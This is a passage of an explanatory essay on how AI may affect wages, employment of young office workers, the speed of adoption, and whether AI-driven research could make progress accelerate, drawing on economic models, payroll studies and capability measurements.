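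The table keeps the amount of capital fixed. In reality, automation makes investment more profitable, and more capital makes the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Which tasks machines take | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all | They rise by about 2% a year |
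| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some remain out of reach for good | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

The model's results depend mainly on whether it assumes that human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save. If there are always harder tasks, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages keep growing in the long run if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year. Up to 9%, faster automation makes wages grow faster. The exact figures depend on rough guesses about saving and productivity, but the model itself implies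 some limit on how fast automation can proceed if wages are to keep growing.

Adding natural resources in fixed supply to the simulation makes the outlook for wages worse. If those resources account for a tenth of the economy, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. That seems too pessimistic as a forecast, because the simulation leaves out inventions that help people get more from the same land or ore. Wages rose over the past two centuries even though land was scarce throughout. Korinek and Suh find that AI that speeds up invention would raise wages as well as profits. Restrepo's equations for AI that does science imply the same, although labour's share of income still goes to zero.

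The two models conflict less than they seem to. When wages "collapse" in the table, they fall back to 1, the wage without any automation, rather than to zero. The baseline for Restrepo's guarantee is also an economy without any computing. Today's workers already earn more than they would in that economy because they work with machines, so his guarantee allows a large pay cut.

Governments could try to slow automation. Korinek and Suh find that this could bring workers significant gains in an AGI scenario, though society would give up a growing share of its potential output. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) recommends adaptable policies, because the scenarios differ so much and nobody knows which will happen.

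### Which kind of AI the precedent fits

The motor vehicle is a good precedent for AI, with workers in the position of the drivers, if two conditions hold. The first is that AI takes over some tasks but leaves plenty for people, including most of the new ones. AI could be extremely useful and still do this, just as the railway ended one kind of work for horses and created more of another. The second is that AI spreads slowly enough for investment to keep up and for young people to choose other careers, as they did when trucks were coming.

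The precedent is a poor one for AI that can learn any new task as fast as a person can and do it for less. Retraining wouldn't help for long, because the AI could learn the workers' new occupations too, much as the power loom mechanised the weaving that spinners had turned to. Workers would then be closer to the position of the horses, except that workers can vote and own shares in the machines. The precedent would partly apply to AI that could do office work but not physical work. The effects might resemble the burst of automation, in which wages recover after about nine years, but that could be too late for someone who is 58 when it begins.

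We can't tell from two centuries of rising wages which kind of AI we will get, because wages rise for a long time in both cases in Korinek and Suh's model. Better evidence would be whether companies that adopt AI give the new work it creates to people or to more AI.

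## What has AI done to jobs and output so far?

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI has had no obvious effect on the total number of jobs in the United States. AI may have made it harder for young people to get a first office job, but economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI rather than remote work, the pandemic or weak hiring in general. There is less evidence on output, but it suggests that large gains on single tasks lead to much smaller gains in what reaches customers.

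### Amodei's unemployment warning

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In November 2026 the US unemployment rate was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). The fastest version of his forecast, in which this happened by May 2026, was therefore wrong, but the slowest runs until May 2030.

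The 4% unemployment rate makes the job market look a little better than it is. The labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) shrank by about 1.04 million over the year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). If all of them had kept looking without finding work, the rate would be about 4.6%. But economists suggest that older workers retired and that tighter immigration rules kept others out. The number of people outside the labour force who want a job also fell in November.

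US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Hotels, restaurants and bars lost over 26,000 jobs, but chatbots can't do most of that work. The AI boom has also created jobs in construction, where firms cut 4,000 jobs in 2025 but have added 95,000 in 2026, partly to build data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November as unemployment rate falls* (2026). The jobs building data centres may end when construction does.

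For unemployment to reach even 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed Americans would have to rise by about ten million, or roughly 240,000 a month from now on. The monthly figures don't yet show a rise like that.

### How payroll records reveal a gap for young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

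The economists match each job title to a standard occupation and give each occupation an exposure score. The scores come from an earlier study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 rated how susceptible thousands of work tasks were to automation by language models. They then sort occupations into five groups by exposure and count the workers of each age in each group. A high score means that AI could probably do much of the work, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

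Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the three less exposed groups. Employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 people employed at the start). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

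Overall employment in the sample grew by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed occupations. This is consistent with a large gap for young workers because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample. Of those, 57% worked in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would be at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. A loss of that size could ruin many graduates' plans without showing up clearly in the national unemployment rate.

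The gap has opened because employers have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The teamsters' trade also lost its young entrants first, but those young men stayed away by choice, and a shortage of willing workers should push pay up. Base pay in jobs exposed to AI has hardly changed compared with pay elsewhere, which suggests that employers want fewer beginners. This evidence is weaker than it looks because base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, and wages often respond slowly.

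Anthropic publishes data on which work tasks people bring to Claude and whether Claude does the task for them (automation) or helps them do it. Among young workers, employment fell by about 10% more for each standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) increase in an occupation's lean towards automation. The effect shrinks steadily with age. For workers aged 41 to 49, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people used AI as a helper. Any other explanation for the gap would also have to account for this pattern.

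### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) think that explanation is flawed and point to interest rates as a possible cause, which rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared.

Another is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that managers find beginners harder to supervise and train from a distance, so firms that work remotely prefer experienced people. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home. The correlation between AI exposure and suitability for remote work is 0.77, where 1 means an identical ranking, so a study that looks only at AI may also measure the effect of remote work.

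Lambert and Schindler tested this with data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, much higher exposure to either predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both at once, the effect of remote work remained but the effect of AI mostly disappeared. They also found that firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors.

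Two other results support them. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than others, but found no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

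The Stanford economists ran the same test on their payroll data and got a different result. The table shows their estimates of the change in employment at ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. The ranges are based on the standard errors they report.

| Held constant | Gap in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
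| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make no difference here, but the measure mainly captures their effect on industries that make goods, so it may miss some of their effect on office jobs. Remote work reduces the gap a little. The two teams may disagree because Lambert and Schindler classify jobs by seniority, using online career profiles and job advertisements, while the Stanford team groups workers by age, using payroll records.

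Education matters most. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves and could be zero. But this comparison may also remove some of AI's effect, because language models are good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. The true figure could therefore lie between the two estimates, or outside them if the sample is unusual.

The timing is also a problem for the AI explanation. David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. AI can't have caused that part of the decline. He suggests that remote work prepared the way for AI by splitting junior office jobs into routine tasks that a machine could later read and do, in which case both sides are partly right.

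In a follow-up report in February, the Stanford team acknowledged that meaningful effects of AI may have started as late as 2024, according to 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*. Measured by yearly averages, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths had already reached 13 points by 2024, and it was about 20 points in mid-2026. If AI's effects began only in 2024, something else probably explains most of the gap. The best counterargument is that the gap kept growing. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic but had lost that advantage by late 2022. A return to normal would have stopped there, but their position worsened by about another 17 points.

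### Does the gap exist outside the payroll sample?

Large firms and exposed occupations are overrepresented among ADP's customers. In the government's American Community Survey, the gap from 2022 to 2024 was only 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 21 and 23 points. The sources differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Some graduates rejected by law firms and software companies may have found similar work in hospitals and schools. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the difference.

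Government employment records offer some support. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the 20% of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring, as in the payroll data.

Other studies find less of an effect. Rost and Stephany's review, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), cites one by Robert Fairlie and Wu that found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates compared with other people. It also cites a study of job advertisements in 110 economies, in which demand fell for occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. The Economic Policy Institute reports in *Class of 2026* (2026) that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees, which it takes as a sign that AI isn't the main cause.

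These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café adds to the Stanford gap but not to the unemployment rate, because she is employed. She may also have taken a job that would otherwise have gone to someone without a degree. Still, a general shortage of vacancies is a simpler explanation for rising unemployment in both groups.

The Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks American jobs for signs of AI's influence, reached a similar view. In October 2025, before the gap widened further, its director, Martha Gimbel, told Fortune that any effects were "very specific impacts in very targeted populations" and that a slowing economy probably mattered more than AI to young job seekers.

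AI probably explains part of the gap, especially the part that has opened since 2024. But the 19% figure measures how far one group of workers has fallen behind another, mostly in large firms, so it doesn't show how many jobs AI has destroyed.

### Denmark, where researchers know who uses AI

Exposure scores don't measure whether a particular worker uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) avoid this problem in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as marketing, IT support and teaching, and linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared how pay and hours changed for workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and for those that hadn't.

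In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI had no effect on earnings or hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and they can rule out changes larger than 2%. This also holds for heavy users, early adopters and early-career jobs.

The Danish study is stronger evidence than exposure scores, but it could miss some effects. If AI led every employer in an occupation to hire less, whether or not they had adopted it themselves, comparing adopters with non-adopters would not reveal the decline. The records also end in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could work for hours on their own. The study is therefore strong evidence against large effects from early chatbots, but much weaker evidence about the effects of 2026 systems.

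For now, some of the new work that AI creates goes to people, as the adaptation vision requires. Danish employers gave workers new tasks, such as supervising AI, producing content with it and fitting it into other systems.

German managers' plans are less reassuring. Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 firms, who said they expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, mostly of juniors but also of experienced staff. These are only intentions, but they contradict the researchers' prediction that firms would want more experienced people to supervise the AI. The researchers then asked the managers to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity and say whether they would meet it with AI or a new junior employee. Managers randomly assigned to read about tasks that need judgement were less willing to use AI than those who read about standardised tasks, by about half a point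 on a five-point scale.

### Why faster workers may not mean more output

Humlum and Vestergaard estimated in 2025 that chatbots saved users an average of 3% of their working time, or 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. Little of that gain reached their wages. If half of all workers saved that much time and used all of it to produce more, the economy's output would rise by about 1.5%. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal changes in productivity. Workers may instead use the time to improve their work, take longer breaks or check what the chatbot wrote.

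Software is a better test, because AI's effect on individual programmers is much larger. In September 2026, MIT Sloan summarised a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang under the title *AI boosts worker productivity*. The study found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

The first drop, from 180% to 30%, makes sense if writing code is only part of a programmer's job. By the same arithmetic as in the drug trials, making one step 2.8 times as fast increases total output by 30% if that step was about 36% of the work. Programmers still have to decide what to build, test it and agree with colleagues that it is ready. Some of the extra coding activity may also be mistakes and corrections, in which case it overstates how much useful code people write.

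The second drop occurs because people have only so much time to try new software, so when everyone releases more of it, developers mostly compete for the same users. A single developer with AI might take many users from rivals, while developers as a whole gain few. The same could happen when lawyers write longer briefs or companies send more advertising. AI that learns to test and release software would remove the cause of the first drop, but developers would still be competing for users' limited time.

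Download counts miss some benefits. If a programmer writes a small tool for her own use, it may save her hours, but nobody downloads it. So AI may have added value even where downloads are flat. Flat downloads do show, however, that claims about how much faster people work are a poor guide to how much richer a society has become.

### What each vision leads us to expect by now

The adaptation vision fits the record best. People who hold it expect steady total employment, trouble in a few occupations and new tasks for workers. They would also expect job losses to appear before new jobs do. *AI and the Two Margins of Work: Why Job Losses Show Up Before Job Creation*, a November 2026 paper, includes evidence on the growth of existing and new firms in 84 American industries from 1978 to 1998. Payroll data that follow a fixed set of firms could miss jobs at new ones, although the Stanford gap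 looks similar when the economists let firms enter and leave the sample.

People who hold the utopian vision would hope to see output rising quickly, and the software results fairly count against their bolder claims. But Amodei's compressed century starts only when "powerful AI" arrives, so today's output is a weak test of it. The loss-of-control vision implies very little about jobs at this stage, because an AI system could become dangerous before many firms had replaced their staff. Low unemployment is also no evidence that people can control such a system.

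Small effects also fit both slow adaptation and the start of very fast change. Suppose AI eliminates 0.4% of jobs every year from 2023 in one scenario, while in another it eliminates 0.1% in 2023 and a share that doubles each year after that. The table shows the total share of jobs lost by the end of each year (the numbers are invented).

| Year | Steady change | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
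| 2024 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2026 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 2028 | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| 2030 | 3.2% | 25.5% |

At the end of 2026, the two worlds have lost almost the same number of jobs, and ordinary hiring could hide either loss. Four years later, one has a modest problem and the other a catastrophe. We can therefore tell little about which world we are in from the total so far, and more from how fast it grows.

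By that test, the Stanford gap does not yet look like the second world, because it has widened steadily without speeding up. It grew by 15 points in the 32 months to July 2025, just under half a point a month, and by 4 points in the next 11 months, slightly over a third of a point a month. This is only mild evidence for slow change, since hiring responds with a delay and the most capable AI agents are only months old. Acceleration might show up first as a gap among slightly older workers. For ages 26 to 30, the estimate is about 5 points in the Stanford team's main sample, which could be chance, and 7 points in a second sample, which probably isn't.

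## How quickly will more capable AI change society?

The labour data fit both slow change and the early years of very fast change. To judge which is more likely, we can look separately at how fast AI is improving and how quickly people adopt existing capabilities, because AI could improve enormously inside a few laboratories while most hospitals and insurance offices change little.

### Why change might take decades

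The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, even if the technology keeps improving quickly.

They distinguish invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products built with those methods) and diffusion, which also requires organisations to rearrange their work. In a talk on the essay, Narayanan split diffusion into two stages and gave every stage its own measure.

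| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of whether users work better with it | A product has to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
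| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

A high benchmark score therefore shows progress only at the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

Slow adoption can also hold back invention. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But their progress took over two decades, because developers couldn't let an unsafe car practise freely.

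### What held electricity back?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric factory. In steam-powered factories, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners who merely replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) recounts how factories moved to separate motors for individual machines between 1880 and 1930. This saved energy, but the bigger benefit was more output from the same workers and capital. To get it, owners had to redesign the building around the production line and change how they hired and trained people.

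The economist Paul David imagined an observer in 1900 who saw electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David (1990) notes that industrial productivity growth slowed in Britain and the United States between 1890 and 1913. By Narayanan and Kapoor's count, the benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station. American manufacturing productivity then grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, so a long delay can still end in rapid change.

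Limited finance and infrastructure may also help explain the delay. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) uses records of individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. It finds large gains from electricity, and emphasises these two obstacles in explaining why many manufacturers still didn't adopt it. Even a manager who understood production lines couldn't electrify a mill without a power line or a loan.

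Most offices already have computers and an internet connection, so AI should spread faster than electricity did if money and wiring caused much of the delay. If the delay came mostly from reorganising work, electricity is a better guide to AI. Both probably contributed, so 40 years looks more like a high estimate for AI than a typical one.

### Where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where errors do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models are harder to understand, so their failures are harder to foresee.

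Their cautionary example is a tool that the hospital software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

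This is a good reason for hospitals to adopt AI slowly, but it is weak evidence that they do, because hospitals were already using the tool when the problem was discovered.

Radiology supports the argument better. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that the profession is now forecast to grow for decades, and that this growth doesn't seem to depend on any particular skill at which radiologists still beat AI. This may be partly because a radiologist's job is more than a list of separate tasks.

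### How fast are people adopting AI?

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which people had taken up faster than personal computers. But Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) summarises the point as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but it can't make them use it.

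They report that few people chose to use "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. The low early use supports their claim that habits change slowly, but the later rise shows that a better product can get round a habit almost at once.

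They also criticise a popular chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, since ChatGPT apparently took about another year to reach 200 million. Growth later picked up again, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But weekly users are a crude measure, because someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts as much as a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day.

Figures for firms are less dramatic. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) cites Census data in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms will use AI in a little under five years. Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI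 agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

AI companies' revenue is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is barely in use. According to the forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, OpenAI's revenue grew by 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by about 800%, and Anthropic then tripled its revenue in a single quarter of 2026. Tripling every quarter for a year would multiply revenue by 81. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says Anthropic's growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. The revenue fits the survey figures if a minority of customers, such as software companies, use AI very heavily while most firms hardly use it.

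### Could AI speed up its own diffusion?

Critics think Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with the wrong technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that AI resembles social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread within years. oliviahelens also objects that a survey of adults leaves out companies that connect AI directly to their own software, but concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the labour market in 2035. The main objection is that slow adoption is better evidence about institutions than about AI, so it can't show that AI is an ordinary technology.

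Unlike electric motors, AI agents can also help firms adopt them, which could speed their spread. People had to redesign factories around motors, but an agent can use the same programs and forms as an office worker, so a firm may not need to replace its old systems first. An agent can also write code to connect old systems and explain new procedures to staff. If agents do this well, they will take over some of the work that slowed the spread of earlier technologies.

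AI use can grow quickly within a workplace. According to OpenAI figures reproduced by Willison, the company's median researcher went from spending almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. But few workplaces are so well suited to AI, because OpenAI's staff are experts, their work is already digital, and a failed experiment seldom hurts anyone.

An AI agent can't give itself permission to read patients' records or accept legal liability for a wrong diagnosis. Much of the knowledge in an organisation also isn't written down. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier software has already sped up the easy parts of many jobs, so the remaining bottlenecks are often legal or political. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are well known. In 2025 OpenAI was sending engineers to work with the tractor maker John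 Deere and directly with farmers, which suggests that businesses needed help to put the models of the time to use. If customers need fewer of these engineers as agents improve, that would be good evidence for the critics.

### How fast is AI itself improving?

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. It estimates how long various tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which an AI system has a 50% success rate.

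| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks hard enough for it to fail. Without them, they can't tell how far the system exceeds the top of the scale. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A system with a 16-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks that take a person two working days, a success rate far below what most employers would accept.

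The doubling time matters more for forecasts than any single value of the horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project were all close to four months. A doubling time of d months gives a yearly growth factor of 2 to the power of 12/d. The last column multiplies a 16-hour horizon by each factor.

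| Doubling time | Growth in a year | 16 hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 17 times | 275 hours, or seven working weeks |
| 4 months | 8 times | 128 hours, or three working weeks |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 52 hours, or just over one working week |

These rates soon produce very different results. In September, a paper by more than 20 researchers said that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026). Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a four-month doubling time gives about ten months of work by June 2028, and a seven-month doubling time gives about six weeks. The claim therefore fits the trend, as long as the trend continues and a 50% success rate is enough.

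The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines 37 benchmarks into one number. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024, to about 14 or 15 points a year. Since GPT-5 the rate has been about 16 points a year, so progress has stayed fast but barely accelerated further. The index has no natural unit, though, so a ten-point gain doesn't show how much more useful a system has become.

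Individual benchmarks can go from almost impossible to too easy to be useful in little more than a year. In July 2025, when Epoch launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had found many errors and replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, but the corrections can't explain a jump of that size.

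Narayanan and Kapoor compare benchmarks to false summits, because researchers who reach one discover that the real peak is further on. The comparison is often right, but it now fits mathematics poorly. The systems that beat the benchmarks there went on to prove theorems that mathematicians had wanted to prove for decades.

Extrapolation has also misled people before. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount that the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and concluded that progress in general was accelerating. He later predicted that it would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. As with coal, a trend can hold for generations and still end when an input runs short. AI's most obvious input is computing hardware. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI chips has doubled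 every seven months since 2022. This can't continue indefinitely without far more money and electricity.

### When does self-improvement accelerate?

Better AI might compensate for a shortage of chips by finding more efficient methods. This kind of feedback is called recursive self-improvement, though people use the phrase for very different things. METR (2026) lists definitions including any feedback from AI to AI research, feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and growth that needs no people. Recursive self-improvement began long ago by the loosest of these definitions but hasn't started by the strictest.

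In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress could keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Whether it happens depends on two opposing effects: better AI helps researchers find improvements, but the easy improvements run out.

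Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to double the efficiency of its algorithms, so that it can train an equally good model with half as much computation. Each doubling takes 50% more research than the last, but also gives the researchers better AI, which makes them more productive. If their productivity rises by 80%, the next doubling takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.8 = 10 months. The table shows the result for three productivity gains (all the numbers are invented).

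| | 20% more productive | 50% more productive | 80% more productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Third | 18.8 | 12 | 8.3 |
| Fourth | 23.4 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Fifth | 29.3 | 12 | 5.8 |

AI helps with AI research in every column, but progress speeds up only in the last one. There, each doubling of efficiency takes five sixths as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings would take 72 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth. In theory, efficiency would become infinite within that time, but in practice something needed for progress would run short first.

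Their general condition for acceleration is

a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Here a is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the pace of new improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on that pace, and c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability. In the example, a is about 0.42 and b × c is 0.26, 0.58 or 0.85 depending on the column, so a + b × c is about 0.68, 1 or 1.26. In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1 and there is no b × c term to make up the difference, so steady progress requires ever more researchers.

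Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From the gains that AI engineers report, they put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents. These gains compound, so if the index rises by 15 points in a year, 9% a point would make researchers 3.6 times as productive, while 15% a point would make them about eight times as productive.

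By this estimate, AI isn't yet in a self-sustaining acceleration. But the figure has been rising, and it could be wrong in either direction. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, AI is further from the threshold than the estimate suggests. METR, where two of the economists work, described the calibration in July as "very loose" and a first draft. It also said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

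An acceleration could also begin and then fade. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so an AI that produces many good ideas may still have to wait for experiments. Training data could run short, or AI could lack the judgement to choose worthwhile projects. Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI gets much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else, in which case laboratories would report rapid progress that few people outside them noticed.

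### What the laboratories report

The companies' own figures show AI doing a rapidly growing share of their work. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its software in May 2026, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, which also reports that code output per person has risen eightfold. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, so they deserve some caution.

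The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work. A person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Outside the laboratories, AI raised coding activity far more than it raised software releases, and the same may be true inside them. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, Marcus argues that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control, and that AGI will require new ideas. He described the evidence on code fairly. The newer claim that Claude leads research projects is harder to dismiss as mere coding, but nobody outside Anthropic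 can easily check it.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. If the robot reaches only the low branches, it can fill many baskets on the first day and then add very little. We would badly overestimate its value if we assumed that every day would be like the first.

METR tested how much AI models could add to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. By METR's very uncertain estimate, a person needs about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to make it another 1% faster. Six AI models started from one of the best existing versions, with up to $10,000 each to spend, and made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The test was hard because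 people had already found most of the easy improvements, but it was fair because a laboratory at the frontier faces the same problem.

Other analyses reach similar conclusions. Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) finds no upward trend in how well OpenAI's models do on the company's real research tasks. Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. The Epoch index hasn't started to rise much faster in 2026, as it should have if self-improvement had already taken off.

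### Would a breakthrough in the laboratory reach everyone else?

Narayanan and Kapoor say they hardly discuss self-improvement because it wouldn't change their conclusion. An AI that can redesign its own algorithms still faces the external obstacles to building and using powerful systems. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists obstacles that would remain even if models improved quickly, including court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition. The forum post *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* goes further, arguing that nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that this supply comes only from slow, expensive work in the real world. If so, AI couldn't become superintelligent inside a data centre.

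The argument is convincing for medicine, which depends on trials in people, but less so for mathematics and programming, where a computer can both generate the problems and check the answers. AI research is in between, since its experiments require a lot of computing power but no patients or customers.

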